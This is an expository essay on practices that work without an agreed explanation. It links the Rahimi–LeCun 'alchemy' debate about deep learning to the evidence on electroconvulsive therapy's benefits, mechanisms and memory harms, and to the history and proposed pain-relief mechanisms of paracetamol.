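# Working technologies and treatments that never gained an explanatory theory

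## What it means for a technology to work without an explanatory theory

People often rely on a technology or medical treatment for decades without an agreed explanation of why it works. Doctors give electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression, lithium for bipolar disorder, paracetamol for pain and general anaesthetics for surgery, and researchers have not settled how any of them works. Engineers use rules drawn largely from measurement to account for turbulent flow when designing pipelines and aircraft, and for friction and wear when designing machines. Interest in such practices has grown because of deep learning, the method behind current artificial intelligence, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Its practitioners disagree about how well anyone understands it and how much that matters.

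### The alchemy dispute

The disagreement became public in December 2017 at NIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, was accepting an award for an older paper he had written with Benjamin Recht, and he said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's news report *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he credited the alchemists with discovering metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and it took the scientific revolution to dispel such beliefs. Rahimi was worried because learned systems were entering healthcare and public debate, and he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

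He and Recht explained themselves a few days later in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). Practitioners train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce its error. Two software issue reports showed that changing the order in which a computer adds numbers could dramatically change the result of this procedure. (They conceded that a third example from the talk was an ordinary software bug.) They also discussed batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network during training, which they admired but said they did not understand. They wrote that by "alchemy" they had meant a method that gets practical results, and that they wanted better experiments more than additional mathematics.

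Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, had answered the day after the talk. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering artefacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding": the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, and radio before information theory. His explanation was that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance. He thought the demand for theory had already done damage, because researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, in favour of methods they could prove things about. He compared them to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.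 *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a theorist's blog post, accepts this criticism when the aim is a working product. When the aim is to understand the field, it defends starting with the cases theorists can already analyse and working outward from them.

Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their first exchange suggests. Within hours, Rahimi wrote that he was asking for "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun agreed that simple theorems are good but, as Synced reports, added that ones specific to neural networks might never come, for the same reasons that mathematicians have no analytical solution for the equations of fluid flow or for the motion of three bodies under gravity. This reservation fits poorly with his list of inventions.

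In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", a claim that runs against LeCun's history. Developers choose a network's architecture, data and training algorithm, and its internal workings then emerge, a process he likens to the growth of a plant. A footnote lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, among them economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain. These examples barely weaken his claim about technology, because nobody manufactures them to do a job or prescribes them. Lithium and general anaesthesia challenge the claim more, because people do make and use them for a purpose.

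Rahimi wanted to know why a training technique works at all, while Amodei wants to know what goes on inside the finished model. *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018), a news report for the journal Science, separates the alchemy problem Rahimi raised from the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how a particular AI reached its conclusion. Amodei argues that because developers do not understand a model's internal mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. Medicine and engineering offer a good deal of evidence on whether not knowing a mechanism prevents prediction.

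### Theories that arrived late

LeCun is right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen built the first commercially successful steam engine with a piston and cylinder in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. As *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) recounts, Carnot compared the production of work from heat to the fall of a body and saw that an engine needs a difference in temperature. Starting in 1850, Rudolf Clausius reworked Carnot's principle into the second law of thermodynamics.

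Carnot's result gave engine builders a limit on efficiency. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives it off at a lower temperature T₂ can convert at most the fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of that heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 kelvin), the limit is about 19 per cent. A builder could use careful records of past engines to tell which were better, but he could not have learned from them how much improvement was possible.

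The theory came sooner for aeroplanes. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and Frederick Lanchester (in 1907) and Ludwig Prandtl (in 1918–1919) independently developed the theory that predicts how lift varies along a wing, given its shape.

Aspirin is an example from medicine. Felix Hoffmann made the compound in pure and stable form in August 1897, and by 1904, according to the review *Acetylsalicylic Acid*, annual production had passed 25 tonnes. Another review, *Aspirin*, notes that households took it for fever, pain and inflammation for many years while its mechanism remained unknown. In 1971, 74 years after Hoffmann's synthesis, John Vane showed that it inhibits the formation of prostaglandins, which Nobel Prize Outreach's *John R. Vane* describes as hormone-like substances that govern several important processes in the body. Later studies traced the drug's action against blood clots to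 a chemical change it makes to an enzyme in platelets.

All these stories end with a theory, because an invention can "precede" its theory only if the theory eventually comes. A list like LeCun's therefore leaves out inventions that still lack one. It shows that the delay can run from a few years to more than a century, but not what happens when no theory ever arrives. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, a column that supports LeCun's view, adds the example of ships, which people built and improved for millennia before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid motion. The column closes with the hope that today's tinkering with AI will lead to deeper understanding, though the earlier cases don't guarantee that it will.

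Researchers disagree about whether deep learning will gain a theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that one is already emerging, and they too cite the steam engine and the aeroplane. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites James Watt as a precedent for the opposite conclusion, that in complex systems of this kind practice comes before theory and "may permanently outpace it". Because both sides can cite the steam engine, it does little to settle the disagreement. Practices that have already gone a long time without a theory are better evidence of what working without one is like.

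The historian Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 economics prize, argued from historical sources that innovation sustains itself only when people know why something works as well as that it works (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025). Before the industrial revolution, people often lacked the explanation, which made it hard to build on a discovery. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) makes a similar argument against engineers who think concrete results are enough guidance, comparing them to structural engineers who claim not to need models of wind shear. However, Mokyr's finding concerns the pace of improvement over centuries, and a treatment can stop improving and remain usable. Rahimi and Amodei are concerned with unforeseen harm, which has to be assessed from safety records.

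### Theory, mechanism, empirical law and tested range

An *explanatory theory* derives what a technology does from its underlying causes and predicts when it will stop doing it. For example, the piston of an old hand pump lowers the pressure in the pipe, and the atmosphere, which presses on the water in the well, pushes the water up. The air can support a column of water p/(ρg) high, where p is the air pressure, ρ is the density of water and g is the acceleration of gravity. At sea level, this height is about 10 metres. The theory therefore explains both how the pump works and why no such pump, however good its piston, can raise water from 15 metres down. It also implies that the limit is lower on a mountain, where the air is thinner. Simon and colleagues likewise ask that a theory of deep learning be explicit about what it cannot describe, because every branch of physics breaks down outside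 certain conditions.

A *mechanism* is narrower than an explanatory theory. It consists of the parts and steps by which a cause produces its effect, such as a drug's target in the body and what follows when the drug binds to it. In soap, for example, one end of the molecule attaches to grease and the other to water, so rinsing carries the grease away. Knowing this is not enough to work out how much soap a dirty pan needs. Vane likewise discovered a mechanism for aspirin, but it did not by itself let a doctor calculate how much relief a given patient would get.

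An *empirical law*, which philosophers also call a "phenomenological law", is a quantitative rule, fitted to measurements, that predicts an outcome without explaining it. The spring in a kitchen scale follows Hooke's law, F = kx, where F is the weight, x is the distance the spring stretches and k is a number the manufacturer finds by measuring. Simon and colleagues place Hooke's law among the simple empirical laws of physics, with Boyle's and Ohm's. People can use the scale without knowing anything about the atoms in the steel. Deep learning also has empirical laws, called scaling laws, which relate a network's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it.

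The *tested range* of an empirical law or a treatment is the set of conditions under which people have checked it. If the dial of the kitchen scale ends at 5 kilograms, the manufacturer vouches for the scale up to that weight. At 50 kilograms the spring may stretch permanently, but the formula F = kx still gives a number, and nothing about that number shows that it may be wrong. An empirical law differs most from an explanatory theory in this respect. The pump's limit follows from the explanation of how it works, whereas the scale's limit has to come from outside the formula, either from more tests or from knowledge of the metal.

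These terms also show where Rahimi and LeCun talked past each other. When Rahimi and Recht called for controlled experiments, they were mostly asking for sound empirical laws with a known tested range. LeCun defended the field against a demand for explanatory theory, which was the smaller part of their request.

### Degrees of being unexplained

A practice can be unexplained to different degrees. Sometimes there is no accepted account at all, as with aspirin before 1971. Sometimes several partial accounts compete, each fitting some of the evidence, as with paracetamol's pain relief. And sometimes scientists know the basic equations but still cannot derive the result they need. LeCun's example is three bodies under gravity. Newton's law gives the force between each pair, but no general formula gives their later positions, so astronomers calculate the paths step by step. Turbulent flow presents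 a similar problem on a larger scale. Its equations date from the nineteenth century, but engineers still estimate the pressure loss in a rough pipe using a rule fitted to measurements.

Deep learning partly resembles turbulence. Researchers can write down the rule that trains a network and record every number inside it, so the obstacle, according to Simon and colleagues, is complexity rather than opacity. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds the charge of alchemy still current, but grants that many core components of deep learning rest on sound statistical and optimisation theory. It also reports that often nobody can say whether to attribute a behaviour to individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training procedure or the data, a difficulty that brings the field closer to the medical cases. Potts is more hopeful, arguing that neural networks should be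 easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Turbulence is a reason for caution about that argument, since its equations are also deterministic, and knowing them has not been enough to explain it.

### Six cases and four questions

Electroconvulsive therapy, paracetamol, lithium, general anaesthesia, turbulent-flow design, and friction and wear are useful cases because each has decades of use, an unsettled explanation, and a documented safety record. Long use gives rare or slow harms time to appear, and the record makes it possible to check what went wrong rather than guess. Four of the cases concern the human body, which nobody designed, and two concern engineered systems. Deep learning shares features with both groups, if Amodei is right that developers build the conditions and the network grows.

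The same four questions apply to each case:

- What exactly is unknown?
- What can users predict anyway, and over what tested range?
- What harm has the practice done?
- What kept that harm within bounds?

The second question bears directly on Amodei's inference, because a practice with good predictions but no agreed mechanism would show that good predictions do not always require one. The fourth question matters most to anyone who must decide whether to keep using something that nobody can explain.

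All six practices are still in use, which is partly why their records are long enough to study. Because the sample includes only practices that survived, it cannot be used to estimate how often such practices survive.

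## Electroconvulsive therapy

Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) is a psychiatric treatment in which doctors pass an electric current through the head of an anaesthetised patient to cause a seizure. They use it mainly for severe depression that drugs have not relieved, and sometimes for mania, schizophrenia or catatonia, a state in which a person may stop moving and speaking. About a million people a year receive it, according to Read, Kirsch and McGrath in *Electroconvulsive Therapy for Depression* (2019).

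At a modern session, an anaesthetist injects a short-acting anaesthetic and then a muscle relaxant, and gives the patient oxygen through a mask. A nurse fits a mouth guard, because the current makes the jaw clench. The psychiatrist then presses two electrodes to the scalp, either one on each side of the head (*bilateral* treatment) or both on the same side, usually the right (*unilateral* treatment). A few seconds of brief electrical pulses set off a seizure, which usually ends by itself within about a minute. Because the relaxant suppresses most of the convulsion, staff follow the seizure on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The anaesthetist supports the patient's breathing until it returns, and the patient wakes a few minutes later, often confused for a while. Most courses consist of 6 to 12 sessions, two or three a week.

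The charge needed to cause a seizure varies widely from person to person, so many psychiatrists begin the first session with a small charge and raise it until a seizure occurs. The smallest charge that causes a seizure is the patient's *seizure threshold*, and the psychiatrist sets later doses as a multiple of it.

### A founding theory that failed

Convulsive treatment began with the theory that epilepsy and schizophrenia exclude each other. Ladislas Meduna, a psychiatrist in Budapest, believed this in the early 1930s and reasoned that a seizure might therefore eliminate schizophrenia. In 1934 he began to cause seizures by injecting patients with camphor, and later with pentylenetetrazole, which left them conscious and often terrified until the seizure started. In Rome in 1938, Ugo Cerletti and Lucio Bini used electricity instead, which was easier to control and made the patient lose consciousness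 at once.

Meduna was wrong, because epilepsy and schizophrenia can occur in the same person, and people with epilepsy develop psychosis more often than other people do. But some of his patients had improved, and psychiatrists kept using the treatment. They came to value it most for severe depression, which his theory did not cover. LeCun's examples, the steam engine and the telescope, came before their theories, whereas this treatment began with a theory that failed.

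Another early theory held that ECT works by erasing painful memories. It led some psychiatrists to give several treatments in one session to deepen the amnesia, according to *Neurobiological Mechanisms of Electroconvulsive Therapy* (Fetahovic, Janjic et al., 2025). Researchers dropped the theory after finding that other electrode positions and shorter pulses caused less amnesia and still relieved depression.

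### The sham trials and their critics

In a sham-controlled trial of ECT, one group of patients has the full procedure and the other has all of it, including the anaesthetic, except the current. Carney, Geddes and the other members of the UK ECT Review Group (2003) pooled six such trials, with 256 patients, in *Efficacy and safety of electroconvulsive therapy in depressive disorders*. By the end of treatment, real ECT had reduced symptoms by 0.91 standard deviations more than sham ECT (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.27). That is about 9.7 points on the Hamilton scale, which clinicians use to rate the severity of depression. In 18 trials comparing ECT with drugs, ECT reduced scores by 5.2 points more, although only four of those trials required that patients had already failed to respond to a drug.

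The evidence has weaknesses. The sham trials date from 1963 to 1985, and the largest had 70 patients. The smallest effect, 0.17, came from a 1978 trial that placed the electrodes on one side only. Of the 73 randomised trials of all kinds in the review, only two reported how the researchers had concealed which treatment the next patient would get. Only one sham trial reported depression scores six months after treatment. By then the advantage had gone, and the sham group was two points better off, a difference that could easily be chance.

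The psychologist John Read has long criticised ECT because of these weaknesses. He and his colleagues Kirsch and McGrath point out that nobody has run a sham-controlled trial since 1985, so all five meta-analyses that favour ECT draw on the same few old studies. In an earlier review, Read and Bentall found minimal support for a benefit during treatment and none for a benefit afterwards.

Defenders of ECT usually reply that it would be unethical to anaesthetise suicidal patients repeatedly while withholding a treatment that doctors believe works. They also argue that relapse after a short course does not mean the course did nothing, because depression often returns when any treatment stops. The second reply is reasonable, but Read still has a good point that the sham trials offer almost no evidence of lasting benefit. He is less convincing about the short term, because the pooled effect is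 large and, in most of the trials, the people rating symptoms were not told who had received ECT. Patients could still have guessed from their headaches and confusion. The sham groups also improved, and *Sham ECT studies in depressive illness* (Rasmussen, 2009) discusses possible reasons. Some of the recovery that doctors see in ordinary practice must therefore come from something other than the seizure.

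### What the dose experiments ruled out

Better evidence that the electrical treatment itself matters comes from experiments in which every patient had a real seizure. In the best known, *Effects of electrode placement on the efficacy of titrated, low-dose ECT* (1987), Harold Sackeim's group in New York randomly assigned 52 patients to low-dose bilateral or right unilateral treatment. The seizures lasted equally long with both treatments, but bilateral treatment relieved depression far more.

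Sackeim, Prudic and colleagues (1993), in *Effects of Stimulus Intensity and Electrode Placement*, then assigned 96 patients to one of four combinations of dose and electrode placement. Neither patients nor assessors knew which. The low dose was just above the patient's seizure threshold, and the high dose was 2.5 times the threshold. With right unilateral electrodes, 17 per cent of patients responded to the low dose and 43 per cent to the high one. With bilateral electrodes, the rates were 65 and 63 per cent. The difference between the two unilateral groups narrowly missed statistical significance, but when Carney and Geddes pooled seven dose trials with 342 patients, higher doses did better by 4.1 points on the Hamilton depression scale. Columbia University's project description, *Affective and Cognitive Consequences of ECT*, also reports low response rates to low-dose unilateral treatment,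 at 28 and 18 per cent in two separate groups of patients.

All four groups in the 1993 experiment had the anaesthetic, staff attention, an electric current and a seizure, so none of these can explain why one group did nearly four times as well as another. The result rules out the idea that any generalised seizure is enough, but a seizure may still be necessary, since everyone had one. The benefit also cannot depend only on the amount of charge, because the low dose worked as well as the high one with bilateral electrodes. The path of the current, or the parts of the brain the seizure reaches, must matter too, though the experiment could not show which.

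This work established empirically that, with right unilateral electrodes, the benefit grows with the dose relative to the patient's own threshold. Psychiatrists went on to try six times the threshold. *Bitemporal Versus High-Dose Unilateral Twice-Weekly Electroconvulsive Therapy for Depression* (Semkovska and colleagues, 2016) compared that dose with bilateral treatment at 1.5 times the threshold in 138 patients. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 46 per cent of the unilateral group and 42 per cent of the bilateral group reached remission, meaning that their symptoms had almost gone. The unilateral group also remembered more of their own past six months later. Psychiatrists had found by experiment how to get the same benefit with less harm, without agreeing on a mechanism.

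Prediction is poorer outside the tested range. *New insights into the mechanisms of electroconvulsive therapy in treatment-resistant depression* (Ruiz, Haseeb and colleagues, 2025) describes two multicentre trials that compared ECT with the anaesthetic drug ketamine. In one, 62.6 per cent of the ECT patients reached remission. In the other, only 41.2 per cent met the easier standard of a response, usually a halving of symptoms. A psychiatrist who knows the dose and the electrode position still cannot predict how a different group of patients will do, let alone a particular patient.

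### Rival mechanisms

Researchers have proposed many mechanisms for ECT, most of them based on a change measured during or after treatment. Such changes are easy to find because a seizure disturbs so much in the brain and body, and a change that accompanies recovery may not cause it. The dose experiments are a harder test, because a successful mechanism must be weak after a low-dose unilateral seizure and strong after a bilateral seizure of the same length.

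The most familiar explanation is that ECT works by changing the activity of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. ECT alters the activity of serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine, which antidepressant drugs also affect, so this account explains why such different treatments relieve the same illness. But Fetahovic and colleagues report conflicting measurements in animals and humans. In animals, two types of serotonin receptor generally become more active after induced seizures, whereas in patients the binding at both types generally falls. Rybczynski, Maslyk and colleagues (2026) write in *The postictal systems window hypothesis of electroconvulsive therapy in major depression* that the account also fails to explain why ECT works so well in psychotic depression, or why its effects on memory depend on technique.

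Other researchers suggest that ECT may relieve depression by strengthening the brain's own inhibition, since over a course of treatment the seizures get shorter and the threshold for producing them rises. This would fit the dose experiments if weak seizures provoke little inhibition. However, later studies failed to confirm that patients whose threshold rises more also improve more. Delva, Brunet and colleagues, in *Electrical Dose and Seizure Threshold*, found no relation between the two in patients randomly assigned to one of three electrode positions. Studies of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, have produced conflicting results. Fetahovic and colleagues cite scans that show no significant change linked to the benefit, while Ruiz and colleagues cite higher levels in patients who respond.

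Changes in hormones and inflammation could explain why ECT relieves symptoms other than low mood. The seizure triggers a surge of cortisol, prolactin and other hormones, and severe depression often disturbs the system that controls cortisol, along with sleep and appetite. Levels of some inflammatory molecules in the blood fall after ECT, which might ease fatigue and slowed movement in patients whose levels were high before treatment. However, a rise in a single hormone can also occur without recovery, and inflammation in the blood may not reflect what is happening in the brain.

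New neural growth is a better candidate to help explain why benefits build up over a course of ECT. In rodents, induced seizures increase the production of new neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and stronger stimulation produces more of them. This growth is probably too slow to explain why some patients improve after one or two sessions, and the animals often receive stimulation quite unlike clinical ECT.

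A more recent idea involves spreading depolarization, a wave in which brain cells lose their electrical charge and fall silent for a time. In *Multifocal Initiation of Spreading Depolarization by Generalized Tonic-Clonic Seizures*, Smirnova, Karan and colleagues (2026) induced seizures in rats with pentylenetetrazole, the drug Meduna had used. The wave appeared in the cortex of all eight animals with recordable cortical seizures, usually within 20 to 40 seconds of seizure onset, but in the hippocampus only about half the time. It may help end seizures in the cortex and produce the electrical quiet that follows. The researchers cite a recent report of the same waves in patients during ECT, but they call any role for the waves in ECT's effects speculative. The rats were healthy, so the study cannot show that the waves relieve depression.

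To explain these findings, Rybczynski and colleagues propose that the important event is the recovery after the seizure, which they call the postictal window, and not the seizure itself. In their account, electrical activity, blood flow and the patient's orientation return together in the minutes and hours afterwards, while hormones and the immune system respond, and neural growth later consolidates the change. Seizures of equal length could then have different results because the recoveries differ, which would explain the 1987 experiment. The proposal risks being unfalsifiable, because any failed treatment could be blamed afterwards on a window that was too small or badly coordinated. Rybczynski and colleagues do offer a test, however. Measurements of recovery after the first one to three sessions, combined in a way chosen beforehand, should predict remission better than seizure length or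 any single blood marker. No trial has yet tested this prediction.

### Separating benefit from memory loss

Other research has tried to reduce the harm by changing how doctors start the seizure. In magnetic seizure therapy (MST), a coil held against the head produces a rapidly changing magnetic field, which induces a current in the brain. The current stays closer to the surface and covers a smaller area than in ECT, so less of it should reach the regions that handle memory. The designers had a hypothesis about what causes the harm, but they only needed to assume that the benefit depends on a seizure. An earlier, smaller trial had suggested similar relief with faster reorientation and better autobiographical memory, as NIMH reported in *Magnetic seizure therapy as effective as electroconvulsive therapy for treating depression*.

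The largest test so far is CREST-MST, a double-blind trial that Daniel Blumberger and colleagues ran at centres in Toronto, Dallas and San Diego. According to ISEN's *CREST* (2026), a summary and critique by a professional society for brain stimulation, they randomised 239 adults with non-psychotic depression. About 82 per cent had already tried at least two antidepressants without success. Of the 236 who started treatment, 119 had ECT and 117 had MST. The ECT was the kind gentlest on memory, with right unilateral electrodes, very short pulses and a dose of six times the threshold. Patients in both groups continued until they reached remission, dropped out or completed 21 sessions.

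| | ECT | MST |
|---|---|---|
| Remission | 27.8% | 22.5% |
| Response | 48% | 47% |
| Remission of suicidal thoughts | 48% | 48% |
| Worsened autobiographical memory | 17.3% | 2.7% |

Worsened memory here means a drop of at least 25 per cent on a test of how well people recall events from their own lives. MST patients also did better on tests of attention, verbal learning and general cognition, and became oriented sooner after each session. HealthDay (2026) reports that 12 ECT patients and 3 MST patients withdrew because of side effects that were not serious. However, MST patients had more breathing difficulties after treatment and needed more sessions, an average of 14.2 against about 11 for ECT. There were 13 serious adverse events overall and no deaths from treatment.

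The finding on memory is strong, with a probability of 0.0003 of a gap that large arising by chance. The finding on depression is more fragile. The investigators had decided beforehand to call MST "non-inferior" if they could exclude a remission rate 15 or more percentage points below that of ECT. They narrowly succeeded, with a P value of 0.048 against the usual cut-off of 0.05, but enrolment had ended before the trial reached its planned size. A 15-point margin is also wide when only 27.8 per cent of the comparison group recovered. Because nobody had a sham treatment, the trial cannot show how much of either group's improvement came from the seizures, and two weak treatments would also have produced similar results.

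ISEN accepts MST as a possible alternative for non-psychotic patients who refuse ECT because of its effects on memory, but not as a general replacement for ECT. The trial did not allow psychiatrists to switch to bilateral electrodes when unilateral treatment failed, as they often do in ordinary practice, and its patients were younger than most people who have ECT. Even so, the trial is good evidence that much of the memory loss does not come from whatever relieves the depression, since patients in the two groups improved about equally often but lost memory at very different rates. A small pilot trial in bipolar depression, which ReachMD describes in *ECT and MST Trials Show Cognitive Safety Advantage for MST* (2026), supports the same conclusion.

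### Fractures and deaths

In the early years of ECT, patients received no muscle relaxant, and their muscles contracted hard enough to crack vertebrae and sometimes break limbs. From 1940 some doctors gave curare, a plant poison that paralyses the muscles, and in the 1950s they switched to suxamethonium, which wears off in minutes. They used general anaesthesia so that patients would not be awake while paralysed. Fractures became rare and patients still recovered from depression, which showed that the benefit comes from the seizure in the brain and not from the convulsion of the body.

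Deaths associated with ECT are now very uncommon, usually estimated at about 2 per 100,000 treatments, or roughly 1 in 5,000 for a course of ten. Elias, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of electroconvulsive therapy in the context of physiological and medical complexity*, call deaths directly due to ECT extremely rare. The deaths they found in the literature involved conditions such as a recent heart attack, a blood clot in a deep vein, a brain tumour or sepsis, and it was not always clear that ECT was the cause. Doctors can check for most of these conditions beforehand, and an anaesthetist is present in case the heart or breathing fails.

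Over longer periods, people who have had ECT die less often than comparable patients. *Electroconvulsive therapy reduces suicidality and all-cause mortality in refractory depression* (2025) combines five studies and reports 30 per cent lower odds of death after ECT. In those studies, 3.13 per cent of 16,332 ECT patients died, against 6.64 per cent of 19,960 others. *Electroconvulsive therapy* (2026), a review of studies based on health records, reports that most found no added risk of dementia, heart attack or stroke after adjusting for other differences between patients. Neither result comes from random assignment. Doctors may hesitate to anaesthetise people with bad hearts or lungs, for example, in which case the ECT group would have been healthier from the start. The records are therefore better evidence that ECT has no large hidden danger than that it saves lives.

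### The dispute over memory

Memory loss is the harm patients and psychiatrists argue about most. Few dispute that, in the short term, many patients are confused after sessions and have trouble learning new things. *Risk Assessment of Electroconvulsive Therapy in Clinical Routine* cites meta-analyses in which average scores for new learning had returned to their starting level or better within 14 days, but cautions that an average cannot rule out impairment in individuals. For example, if nine patients each gain 2 points on a test because their depression has lifted and a tenth loses 18, the average change is zero.

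Some people report a lasting loss of past memories, including holidays, friendships or years of family life. Ruiz and colleagues describe a Swedish register study of 1,498 patients, in which 25.2 per cent reported worse memory six months after treatment. Remaining symptoms of depression predicted these complaints better than electrode position, pulse width or the number of sessions did, so the complaints may partly reflect low mood. But low mood cannot fully explain them. When Semkovska and colleagues randomly assigned patients to bilateral or unilateral electrode placement, both groups had similar relief from depression, but the bilateral group had worse recall six months later. According to a guideline from Australia and New Zealand, some patients have lasting and disabling gaps in memory.

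Psychiatrists have known for decades how to reduce the risk to memory, but many were slow to do so. In *The cognitive effects of ECT in community settings*, Sackeim (2007) noted that a minority of American practitioners still used sine-wave current, an older form that is worse for memory, and that about half did not adjust the dose to the patient.

Read and his colleagues have also gathered reports of harm through an online survey of people who had ECT and of their relatives and friends. Relatives may notice memory losses that a patient cannot, since people do not always know what they have forgotten, but they may also blame ECT for changes caused by the illness or by drugs. Self-selection is a larger problem, because people who feel injured have more reason to answer than people who recovered and moved on. Nobody knows how many of either group saw the invitation. Such a survey can show what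 the worst outcomes are like and that clinics should look for them, but not how often they occur. Register studies come closer to measuring frequency, although they too lose patients who do not return for follow-up.

Testing each patient's memory of their own past before treatment, and again long afterwards, would be better than either, but the timing of the first test may affect the results. Ruiz and colleagues describe a study in which patients interviewed about their memories within 24 hours before the first session later scored worse, while those interviewed earlier improved. Recalling a memory may make it temporarily unstable. If ECT disrupts unstable memories, testing patients shortly before treatment could cause some of the memory loss that is later measured.

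## Paracetamol: disputed pain relief, understood liver damage

Paracetamol, which North Americans call acetaminophen and often buy as Tylenol, is a drug for pain and fever. *Paracetamol* (Nicolas, Leoni and colleagues, 2026), a review of the drug's history, puts worldwide use at tens of billions of doses a year. Researchers have not settled how an ordinary dose relieves pain, but they have understood the drug's main harm, liver failure after an overdose, for about fifty years. They still argue about both the benefit and the main harm of ECT.

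### An overlooked chemical

Harmon Northrop Morse, an American chemist, first made paracetamol in 1878, but for decades almost nobody used it. Doctors instead gave two related compounds, acetanilide and phenacetin, for fever and pain. When Joseph von Mering tried paracetamol on patients in 1893, he concluded that it harmed the blood, as acetanilide did. He was wrong, possibly because his sample was impure, but the drug's bad reputation helped keep it off the market for half a century.

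In New York in the 1940s, Bernard Brodie and Julius Axelrod investigated why acetanilide sometimes altered the blood's red pigment so that it could not carry oxygen, which turned patients blue. In *The Fate of Acetanilide in Man* (1948), they reported that the body converts a little of the drug into aniline, which damages the pigment, and most of it into paracetamol, which could account for the pain relief. Since the benefit and the harm came from different breakdown products, doctors could give patients paracetamol alone. Brodie's group found that phenacetin also turns into paracetamol in the body.

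Paracetamol went on sale in the United States in 1950 and in Britain, as Panadol, in 1956. Long-term use of phenacetin, a rival painkiller, turned out to damage the kidneys, and by the 1980s paracetamol had largely replaced it. Paracetamol was also gentler on the stomach than aspirin. Nicolas and colleagues argue that these comparisons, which doctors made before large randomised trials were common, led people to regard paracetamol as safe rather than just safer than its rivals.

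### Prostaglandins and an enzyme found in dogs

The oldest explanation of paracetamol's pain relief is that it works like aspirin, but more weakly. Enzymes called cyclooxygenases, or COX, make prostaglandins, which raise body temperature during an infection and make nerve endings more sensitive. John Vane had shown that aspirin blocks these enzymes. In 1972 he and Roderick Flower tested paracetamol on brain and spleen tissue and found that it reduced prostaglandin production much more strongly in the brain. This fitted doctors' observation that paracetamol lowers fever but does little for a swollen joint.

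Later chemists suggested why the two tissues might differ. COX works only after peroxides, a group of reactive molecules, have oxidised it. Paracetamol reverses that step, but inflamed tissue contains so much peroxide that the drug has little effect there.

The account works well for fever but is weaker for pain. *Paracetamol and Caffeine Combination in Pain Management*, a 2025 review, describes the drug's action on pain as still under investigation. *An Updated Review on the Metabolite (AM404)-Mediated Central Mechanism of Action* (2023) cites an experiment in which paracetamol relieved pain in mice without lowering prostaglandin E2 in the brain. Paracetamol relieved the immediate pain of an irritant injected into the paw, but ibuprofen, which certainly blocks COX, did not. The prostaglandin result depends on the dose, however. In *TRPV1 in Brain Is Involved in Acetaminophen-Induced Antinociception*,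 mice given a large injection did have less prostaglandin in the brain. Paracetamol may therefore relieve pain in more than one way, and an experiment at one dose may miss what happens at another.

In 2002 Daniel Simmons and his colleagues discovered a variant of the enzyme COX-1 in the brains of dogs, named it COX-3, and showed that paracetamol inhibited it more than it inhibited the ordinary forms. COX-3 seemed to be the missing target, but people do not make a working version of it. To build COX-3, a cell keeps a stretch of genetic sequence that it normally cuts out. Cells read the sequence three letters at a time. The extra stretch is 90 letters long in dogs but 94 in humans, and because 94 is not a multiple of three, human cells misread everything after it.

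### AM404 in the brain

The third proposal is that pain relief comes from a substance the body makes from paracetamol, not from paracetamol itself. Högestätt, Jönsson and colleagues (2005) traced this conversion in animals. The body first removes part of the paracetamol molecule to make p-aminophenol. FAAH, an enzyme in the brain and spinal cord, then joins p-aminophenol to a fatty acid to make AM404. Mice without FAAH made no AM404.

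AM404 activates TRPV1, a channel in nerve cells that also responds to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. Activating TRPV1 causes pain in the skin but seems to reduce it in parts of the brain. In the proposed mechanism, AM404 opens TRPV1 in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that helps control how much pain the spinal cord passes on. This leads an enzyme called DAGL to make one of the brain's own cannabinoids. The cannabinoid acts on CB1, the brain's main cannabis receptor, and nerve fibres that release serotonin then dampen pain signals in the spinal cord.

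Researchers have tested this chain by removing one link at a time. In various experiments, paracetamol lost some or all of its effect on pain in mice that lacked FAAH, TRPV1 or CB1, or that had received drugs to block them. Some evidence also comes from humans. In a study described in *An Updated Review*, 17 of 26 patients who took 1 gram of paracetamol had detectable AM404 in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord.

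Knockout experiments show that a link is necessary for pain relief, but not that the drug acts on it. For example, the brain's own pain control may depend on CB1, in which case removing the receptor would weaken many painkillers, whatever their target. In *TRPV1 in Brain*, TRPV1 was not necessary at high doses, since the large injection relieved pain even in mice that lacked it.

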